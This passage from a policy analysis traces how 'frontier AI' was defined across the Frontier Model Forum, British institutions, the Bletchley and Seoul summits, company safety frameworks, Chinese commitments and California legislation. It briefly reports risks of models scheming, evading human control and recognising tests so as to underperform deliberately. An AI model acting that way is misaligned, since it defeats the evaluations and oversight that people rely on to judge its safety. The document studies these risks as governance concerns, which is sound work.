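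A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public fears by creating institutions. Others worried that the standards would shut out competitors, especially developers of open models. The working group also has to define "frontier model", and 李 reported that it doesn't expect Meta or many open-model developers to be in the first round of assessments. A company that meets the definition gains a seat at the Forum, but under the new authority it would have to submit its models for assessment, so companies near the threshold may start arguing that their models are not frontier models.

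## The British government and the Bletchley summit

The Frontier Model Forum could use a loose definition because its own members decided who joined. The British government had more reason to be exact, because in 2023 it created a public body to test frontier models and invited other countries to a summit about them. In September officials described frontier AI by its danger, much as the July white paper had, but by late October they described it by comparison with the best models then available.

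### How a taskforce changed its job

On 24 April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the group that had obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Their announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, does not use the word "frontier" and reads mostly as industrial policy. The Taskforce would build "sovereign" national capability in foundation models and encourage their adoption across the economy. It would spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth. They also gave safety a high priority, partly because the public and businesses wouldn't adopt systems they didn't trust.

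A month later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. In June he announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research, and that Britain would host a summit. He also appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the Taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described him as an investor who had co-written an annual report on AI progress since 2018. In April Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times warning against a race to build "God-like AI".

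Hogarth's first progress report, on 7 September, renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Officials now described frontier AI much as the July white paper had, as very capable models that could pose serious risks to public safety. The Taskforce's main work was now evaluating those risks, though less than five months earlier it had been a fund for spreading foundation models through hospitals and schools. This change had begun before the renaming, with Hogarth's appointment and the access deals. The Taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI.

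### "Match or exceed"

In October, officials published a discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*. It defines frontier AI as very capable models that have many uses and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The main examples at the time were the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, though the definition isn't limited to language models.

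The Forum's founders had used very similar wording in July, and British officials may have borrowed it. The officials added the word "match", so their definition included GPT-4 from the start, while the founders' definition had excluded every existing model.

A figure in the discussion paper sets out the summit's scope by plotting capability against generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can do. Frontier AI is high in both. The paper excludes Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is extremely capable but only predicts the shapes of proteins. It also excludes the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the image generator DALL·E 3 as too narrow. Old language models such as GPT-2 could write about anything but are excluded because they wrote badly by the standards of 2023.

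Defining frontier AI by relative capability instead of danger had practical advantages for a government planning a summit. The October definition let ministers name the models and invite their makers without asserting that any particular model was dangerous. Under the July definition, frontier AI may have had no released examples, so ministers would have been inviting people to discuss models that perhaps didn't exist. The discussion paper acknowledges that some experts considered certain risks overstated, and it concludes only that more research is necessary, a modest conclusion that was easier for other governments to accept.

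The definition also covered the ordinary faults of existing models. The discussion paper has sections on bias and unfair treatment and on disruption to jobs, as well as on weapons, cyber-attack and loss of control. The sections on bias and jobs would have been harder to justify if the definition had required severe danger to public safety.

The drawback of a relative definition is that it stops covering a model once rivals overtake it. Yet the discussion paper acknowledges that people with easy access to such a model could keep improving it cheaply.

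### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya.

The Declaration places "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. It repeats the discussion paper's definition almost word for word, but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". This makes potential harm a criterion again, but only for narrow systems, since general models need only be as capable as the best existing ones. Including narrow systems makes sense because a specialised tool for designing viruses could be more dangerous than a chatbot. It also reverses a choice in the July white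 paper, which had left such tools to other laws.

The three texts therefore cover different systems:

| System | July white paper | Discussion paper | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in autumn 2023 | Probably not, as released models didn't yet seem dangerous enough | Yes | Yes |
| A narrow tool for designing more harmful viruses | No | No | Probably |
| AlphaFold | No | No | Only if it could cause harm |
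| A dangerous general model that newer ones have far surpassed | Yes | No, if "today" moves forward with time | No, if "today" moves forward with time |

In the Declaration, the governments called human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy "critically important" issues and affirmed that addressing them was urgent. They then turned to frontier models, which they said could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns and called work on these risks "especially urgent".

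The governments' plans for the two sets of risks differed more than the labels "urgent" and "especially urgent". They welcomed existing efforts in other forums on bias and privacy, but set their own agenda for frontier AI, which included shared scientific research, safety testing and further summits. One of the summit's discussions covered the effects of frontier AI on elections, bias and inequality, but civil society groups had already objected that the event gave too little room to existing harms and the people who suffer them.

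The Declaration imposed no legal duties. The governments agreed that developers of frontier AI had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and reduced risks. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, made a separate agreement with leading companies, also voluntary, that states should take part in testing new models before release. Britain already had a body to do this testing.

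### From safety to security

Sunak used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which replaced the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" had been in the body's name for only two months, and the institute's founding document mostly used "advanced AI" instead. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), explains that the government had interpreted "safety" broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. The institute accordingly planned to test AI systems for effects on society, such as biased outputs, as well as for weak safeguards, loss of control and the ability to help with weapons.

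The institute was not a regulator and could not compel a company to hand over a model. Under this voluntary arrangement, a company that refused risked embarrassment only if someone published its name. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports a 2024 finding by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that some developers had not given the institute access for testing before release. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused, because they regarded refusal as a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley.

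In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise its work on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said its work wouldn't change, and the research agenda it published that spring still included societal resilience and the influence of AI on people's beliefs. The renaming therefore probably narrowed the institute's stated purpose more than its daily work.

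The institute's founders dropped "frontier" from its name and included bias among the things to test. Fifteen months later, a different government explicitly removed bias as part of a focus on security. The earlier concentration on the most capable models may have made this change easier, but the word "frontier" cannot explain it by itself, which complicates the charge that "frontier AI" displaced the AI ethics agenda.

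### People who moved

The British government drew on the July white paper's definition and on people who had worked on the paper or at AI companies. Jade Leung, one of the paper's three main contributors and then an OpenAI employee, became the institute's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the July paper and led Cohere's research arm, was on the panel that reviewed the discussion paper. The panel also included critics such as Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective.

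Some people later moved from government roles to AI companies. Matt Clifford, who advised ministers on the Taskforce in April 2023 and helped to organise the summit, took a senior post at Anthropic in 2026. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, a House of Commons committee chair, described the Anthropic post as a lobbying role in a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and called holding both positions "a clear conflict of interest". Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, after leaving office.

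In February 2024, a House of Lords committee asked for stronger governance and transparency at the institute to guard against regulatory capture, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI*. The institute can't fine or license anyone, so companies can't press it for lighter penalties. But it needs their cooperation to see their models, and they employ much of the expertise it needs. An official who might want a job at a developer, or whose team might lose access to its models, has a reason to soften public criticism. It is therefore important that outsiders can see how the institute tests models and what it finds, although these incentives don't show that anyone has altered a result.

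### The law that ministers promised

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the idea more cautiously that month, but no bill followed in the next two years.

Ministers meanwhile returned to use-based regulation. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In April 2026 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave much the same answer about "the vast majority" of systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that the institute had tested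 more than 30 models. This wording left room for special rules on frontier systems, but neither minister announced any.

The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, complicated matters by abolishing the technology department. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that parts of the department had still not been reassigned. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The disagreement over risks is more basic, because a law against catastrophic misuse and a law against discrimination would need to cover different systems.

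### What the Commons committee wanted

In mid-October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its own inquiry. According to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the first hearing was on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence first and said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of the companies followed, then officials and the AI Security Institute.

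*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, describes frontier AI as the most capable models, which can serve many purposes, unlike a conventional tool built for one task. This definition compares models with the state of the art, but loosely, since it gives no compute threshold and no date for the comparison. It is exact enough for a report to Parliament, but a statute would have to be more exact for companies to tell whether the law applied to them.

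The MPs also worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They noted that Chinese developers were producing more of these models, and that the models were cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. Open-weight models can cause trouble without being the most capable, so the committee treated them as a related problem and did not broaden the term "frontier" to include them.

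The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Five concern what the government can find out. The institute has no statutory right to examine a model, and developers don't have to submit their safety claims to independent verification, produce evidence of safety before release or report incidents. Employees who expose dangers also have too little protection. Four gaps concern control and responsibility. Britain has weak limits on training and on the use of models inside companies, no adequate power to halt a deployment, too few safeguards before an irreversible release, and poor routes to compensation. The last gap is that Britain hasn't defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

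That last gap may be the hardest to fill. Even the Forum's members haven't settled on a common standard. The MPs wanted the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept. Independent tests would help ministers judge how likely a harm was, but ministers would still have to decide whether the benefits justified the risk.

The committee made recommendations on every gap, and thought that no single measure would be enough. It proposed that the government work out a strategy combining five approaches:

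- targeted laws and regulations against known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

This goes much further than the voluntary testing agreed at Bletchley. Powers over training and internal use would apply before any customer had the model, as the development licences in the July white paper would have. The duty to prevent harm is broader, and might last longer, because it wouldn't depend on listing every dangerous capability in advance. But there is no definition of acceptable risk, and a developer would need one to know how much prevention was enough.

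The plan included the AI ethics agenda through its framework of digital rights, though other MPs and peers had covered that agenda in more detail. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had examined discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. Its examples included the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and facial recognition in public places without consent. The committee also objected that developers could pass legal liability to the often weaker organisations that use their systems. It wanted responsibility to rest with whoever was best able to prevent the harm, which meant placing duties on developers too.

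### Burnham's answer

On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. He had just received *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by the chair of the business committee, includes the passages that Burnham read aloud. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and the directors saw evidence that this was speeding up development.

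*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four international guardrails that Burnham proposed. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. Burnham hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Byrne thought the guardrails echoed many of his committee's own principles.

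At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and offered the institute's help to companies that wanted independent evaluations. The only bill he promised to pass, on cyber security and resilience, would strengthen the defences of essential services and require them to report serious attacks. It would help a hospital withstand an AI-assisted attack, but it would not give the institute a right to test the model used in the attack.

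A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law, saying it could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He has a point about Britain's bargaining power. As the business committee had acknowledged, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, and a company might delay a British launch to avoid a demanding test. But the committee was worried about whether British officials can examine new models before release, not just whether British customers can use them. Under the voluntary system, a company can release a model in Britain without letting officials examine it.

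## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

Britain had more success getting promises from companies than passing a law. On 21 May 2024, six months after Bletchley, sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that Britain hosted with South Korea. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out its tests, thresholds and planned responses. It also promised not to build or release a model whose risks it couldn't reduce far enough. None of the White House commitments of 2023 went that far.

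### A promise to stop

Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Officials emphasized the Chinese and Emirati signatures in the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In it, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but expected that governments would have to add regulation.

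AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments define frontier AI nearly as the Bletchley Declaration did, as general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", but they leave out the narrow tools that the declaration had added.

The Seoul commitments address danger separately, through thresholds. Each company must decide at what point a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, explain how it chose that point, and give examples of models that would cross it. It then checks how close its own models are to that point. If safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

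This arrangement avoids the circularity of the July 2023 white paper's definition. Under the Seoul text, a company tests a model because it is among the best, and stops if the tests show too much danger. The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. The text names no dangerous capabilities, gives no figure for acceptable risk, and calls for government input only "as appropriate".

The commitments also condense the eight White House promises into one long sentence. The 2023 promise about research named bias, discrimination and privacy, while the Seoul version mentions only "societal risks".

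### From a capability to a safeguard

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, shows how such a policy works. The company first asks how a model could contribute to severe harm, and works out the minimum set of abilities the model would need. It calls this a critical capability level. The April 2026 version has five:

| Area | What a model at this level can do | Recommended security | Main reason |
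|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyber-attack | Help enough with high-impact attacks to have the same effect | 2+ | Automated defences could limit the damage |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
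| Speeding up AI research | Make AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically | 3 | A thief could use it to build more dangerous models |
| Automating AI research | Replace any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief might soon have far more powerful systems |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google DeepMind added Level 2+, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

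Suppose a new model is unusually good at biology. Before its first public release, testers run "early warning evaluations" based on specific weapons scenarios. They give the model tools and extra computing time, since users will do the same. The company sets an alert threshold below the critical level, because the model may improve before the next full assessment. If the model crosses the threshold, staff and outside experts judge how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. They can also move the threshold if they conclude the danger is still distant.

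A model that reaches the critical level needs two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect its weights from theft. Deployment measures, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and verifying users' identities, make it harder to misuse. Testers try to defeat these measures, and the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then approves or rejects the release.

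Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a report on one model, applies the framework to weapons, cyber-attack, manipulation and loss of control. It finds that AI was automating some components of AI research but not significantly accelerating the whole process. It also considers whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would make any threshold based on test results unreliable.

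The framework leaves a lot to Google DeepMind's judgement. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the company may consider whether a rival has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards. For misuse, the framework requires deployment safeguards before external release but not before further development. It also doesn't identify the body that makes the final decision. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement overall but calls its governance section thin.

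### Who has published one

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul, though Google DeepMind's was only four days old. The other signatories had until the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, to publish theirs. A week later, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, Mistral and xAI.

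The number of companies with frameworks then grew. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to a review of the scientific evidence, counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had proposed such policies in 2023, published the most recent full count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). It found twelve published frameworks and reported that four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories.

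Two of the twelve frameworks came from newer signatories, Magic and Nvidia, so ten of the original sixteen had published. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The commitments ask every signatory for a framework, although a company whose models were well behind the leaders could argue that it had nothing to report because they cover only frontier models.

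The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found little further progress among the nine companies it graded that summer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had frameworks. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had none, about sixteen months after the deadline Mistral and Zhipu had accepted.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Not every company with a framework has promised to stop. Of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six did all three, which is roughly what the Seoul promise requires. They were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

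Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A young field is bound to score low on such criteria, so a more useful comparison is with the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Most companies could therefore do much better by adopting what others already do.

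The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" had no measurable definition. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that under OpenAI's first framework, observers could reasonably disagree about whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Pistillo suggests that standards bodies break each dangerous capability into the smaller skills a model must have first, because these would be easier to test.

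Most companies also scored near zero on searching for risks they hadn't already listed, a serious omission in policies about new capabilities. Pistillo noted that OpenAI's December 2023 framework didn't cover scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, and that tests of a later OpenAI model suggested it could scheme.

The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026, four of the six companies with all three elements (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic, for example, had replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. The institute campaigns on AI risk, but the grading was done by seven outside experts, including Robert Trager, a co-author of the July 2023 white paper. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks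 across the board".

The companies have a reasonable argument, which the Frontier Model Forum had already made, that a careful developer may hold back while less careful ones carry on. Google DeepMind similarly writes that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. But if each company's restraint depends on the others', no company has to hold back first, and the Seoul promise makes no exception for what rivals do.

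It does allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. A company could therefore rewrite its thresholds and still claim to be keeping its word. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Readers also have many revisions to follow. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

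Most frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes control or speeds up AI research. Cohere's and Nvidia's also cover unlawful discrimination. Under the Seoul commitments, each company could decide which risks were severe, so the others could have included it too.

### Paris and New Delhi

Safety was less prominent at the later summits. The British and Korean governments had treated the Paris summit as the deadline for the frameworks, but the French hosts named it the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and the public benefits of AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain said, among other reasons, that the declaration did too little to address national security.

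In New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers made a new set of voluntary "frontier" commitments. They agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs and skills, and to test models better across languages and cultures. Better tests in Hindi, for example, might reveal that some safeguards work only in English. But neither commitment covered dangerous capabilities or when to stop. "Frontier" now referred to the companies at the leading edge, much as it had in the news reports of 2018, and no longer implied a particular danger.

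### Chinese commitments and red lines

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) quotes pledges to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, with red-teaming and "alignment checks". According to Pistillo, the companies also agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risk throughout a model's life.

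Like the text that Britain and South Korea had negotiated, the Chinese pledges ask companies to test before release, attack their own models and decide in advance what level of risk matters. They are broader because they cover all AI models and services, not only the most capable. They seem weaker on halting development, the central point, since neither Pistillo nor Zhang and colleagues mention a promise to do so.

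The word "frontier" appears in a July 2025 update, which five more companies signed. The update asks signatories to assess "risks related to the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields". Here "frontier" describes the field in which the AI is used, not the model. The assessment might therefore cover an ordinary model in an advanced biology laboratory but not a very powerful one that writes advertisements. This reading is closer to use-based regulation than to the British definition, though it rests on one translated phrase. Zhang and colleagues thought the phrase might refer to catastrophic misuse.

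The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published the same month, uses "frontier" much as the British do. It also distinguishes yellow lines from red lines. A model near a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a red line, such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, can lead to limits on further development or release. Under the framework, developers should also forecast a model's abilities before building it, using the regular relationship between compute and performance. The document is a non-binding template for other developers.

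Zhang and colleagues wanted regulators to make such policies compulsory, and argued that the policies would fit easily into Chinese emergency planning. China's emergency law divides the work into four phases: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. A published framework with thresholds and planned safeguards belongs to the first phase, and regular tests for dangerous capabilities belong to the second. The government's national emergency plan of February 2025 already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

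The proposal is only a partial fit, since Zhang and colleagues compared it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and it offers little for the last two phases. Since 2023, China has required providers of public AI services that could influence opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment, which covers discrimination and individual rights as well as "core socialist values". These rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security and much less with catastrophe, so the proposal would still fill a gap. Binding rules on discrimination came before the frontier agenda in China, and the researchers proposed adding to them.

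They also mean that a Chinese company without a framework may still face checks before release. For instance, DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can self-replicate or carry out cyber-attacks, but it hasn't published the results. Outsiders can't tell from this what DeepSeek would do if a model failed a test.

### A wider definition in 2026

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, brought Chinese and foreign experts together that November for *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Qiao Qian, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work. Zeng had welcomed the Seoul commitments and also sat on the Future of Life Institute's panel, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had questioned the claim that OpenAI coined "frontier AI". Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, and from foreign bodies including the British Standards Institution.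 Two contributors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, had helped score the twelve company frameworks.

Their definition sets no compute threshold and includes agents and robots. It also covers models at the limit of capability in "specialized domains". That would include the protein model AlphaFold, which the British had excluded in 2023. The report leaves out military uses but acknowledges that they carry their own risks.

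The paper describes crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing current dangers. It also covers slower effects on employment and education, which most company frameworks omit. For harms that might be widespread and irreversible, it recommends testing before release and setting thresholds in advance, much as the Seoul commitments do. Of the 24 countries whose readiness it assessed, fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for several basic tasks, including reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

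Whether a system counts as frontier AI also depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings. This makes sense for agents, because a model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with access to a company's servers. But it means a developer can't settle whether a model is frontier AI before release, since a customer may later connect it to something new.

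## Frontier AI laws in the United States

American lawmakers defined frontier models mainly by training compute so that companies would know before training began whether a model would count as frontier AI. Nearly all of them set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A presidential order first made that figure official in October 2023, and three states had put it into law by August 2026. By then, at least one developer was building leading models using less compute than that.

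### The order that set the number

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order used the term "dual-use foundation model" instead of "frontier model". "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the order's two definitions.

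The longer one, based on danger, covered a foundation model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, automated cyber-attacks and evading human control. The July 2023 white paper gave the same examples, plus persuasive disinformation. A model with such abilities counted even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent their use.

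That definition is circular, like the white paper's, so the order told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions and set a temporary test until they were ready. A model counted if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. For general-purpose models, whether the reporting duties applied depended only on compute. The lower biological threshold sensibly allowed for the possibility that a specialised model might be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute.

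Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections for the model's weights and their red-teaming results. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed the 10^26 threshold when Biden signed the order. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, so no publicly available model crossed the threshold while it was in force, although it also applied to models still in training. Much of the order dealt with other matters, including discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, and applied to AI of any size.

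### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature was the next to use the number. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The title used the word "frontier", but the bill's duties applied to "covered models", which legislators redefined as the bill progressed.

The version the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The bill would still have applied if better methods later let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute. The final version dropped this performance test and added a condition that training cost more than $100 million.

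The Institute for Law & AI points out that the two conditions work in opposite directions. The May version covered models that met either of its tests, so the performance test could only add models, whereas the final version required models to meet both of its tests, so the cost test could only remove them. In 2024 the cost test changed nothing, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, but it would have exempted more and more large models as computing got cheaper. *SB 1047* also provided for a Board of Frontier Models and for yearly regulations from 2027 to update the definition. Those regulations could have changed the compute threshold, but changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new statute.

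The bill would have required much more of developers than the order did. They would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

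Newsom was right about specialised models, but the executive order had set a lower threshold for one important kind. His second objection is an argument for regulating models by use, which has long been difficult because the maker of a general-purpose model can't list its uses in advance. Exactly a year later, he dropped his objection about size and signed a law with the same compute threshold.

### What changed in SB 53

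Meanwhile, Newsom had convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would disclose how they manage risks, and others could check those disclosures with the help of independent testing, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The report described compute as the most attractive of the thresholds based on the cost of building a model, but recommended that lawmakers usually combine it with other measures.

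Senator Scott Wiener quickly amended another of his bills, SB 53, to put the recommendations into effect. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the bill as a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies. SB 53 became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

SB 53 defines two tiers of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes part of the Seoul promise a legal duty in California.

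The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the National Law Review summarises as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law lets companies decide how to prevent such an incident. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage such risks. A company could therefore comply by publishing a poor framework and following it.

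Earlier, stricter drafts of California's law required independent audits from 2030, set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and let the state's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Removing the attorney general's power matters most for the definition of a frontier model. The California Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

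According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, this review is meant to make the law apply to developers who are themselves "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". SB 53 therefore uses all three ways of defining a frontier model. Its stated aim is to cover the state of the art, but it identifies models by compute and imposes duties that concern danger. The three definitions agree only as long as the most capable models are also the ones that take the most compute to train.

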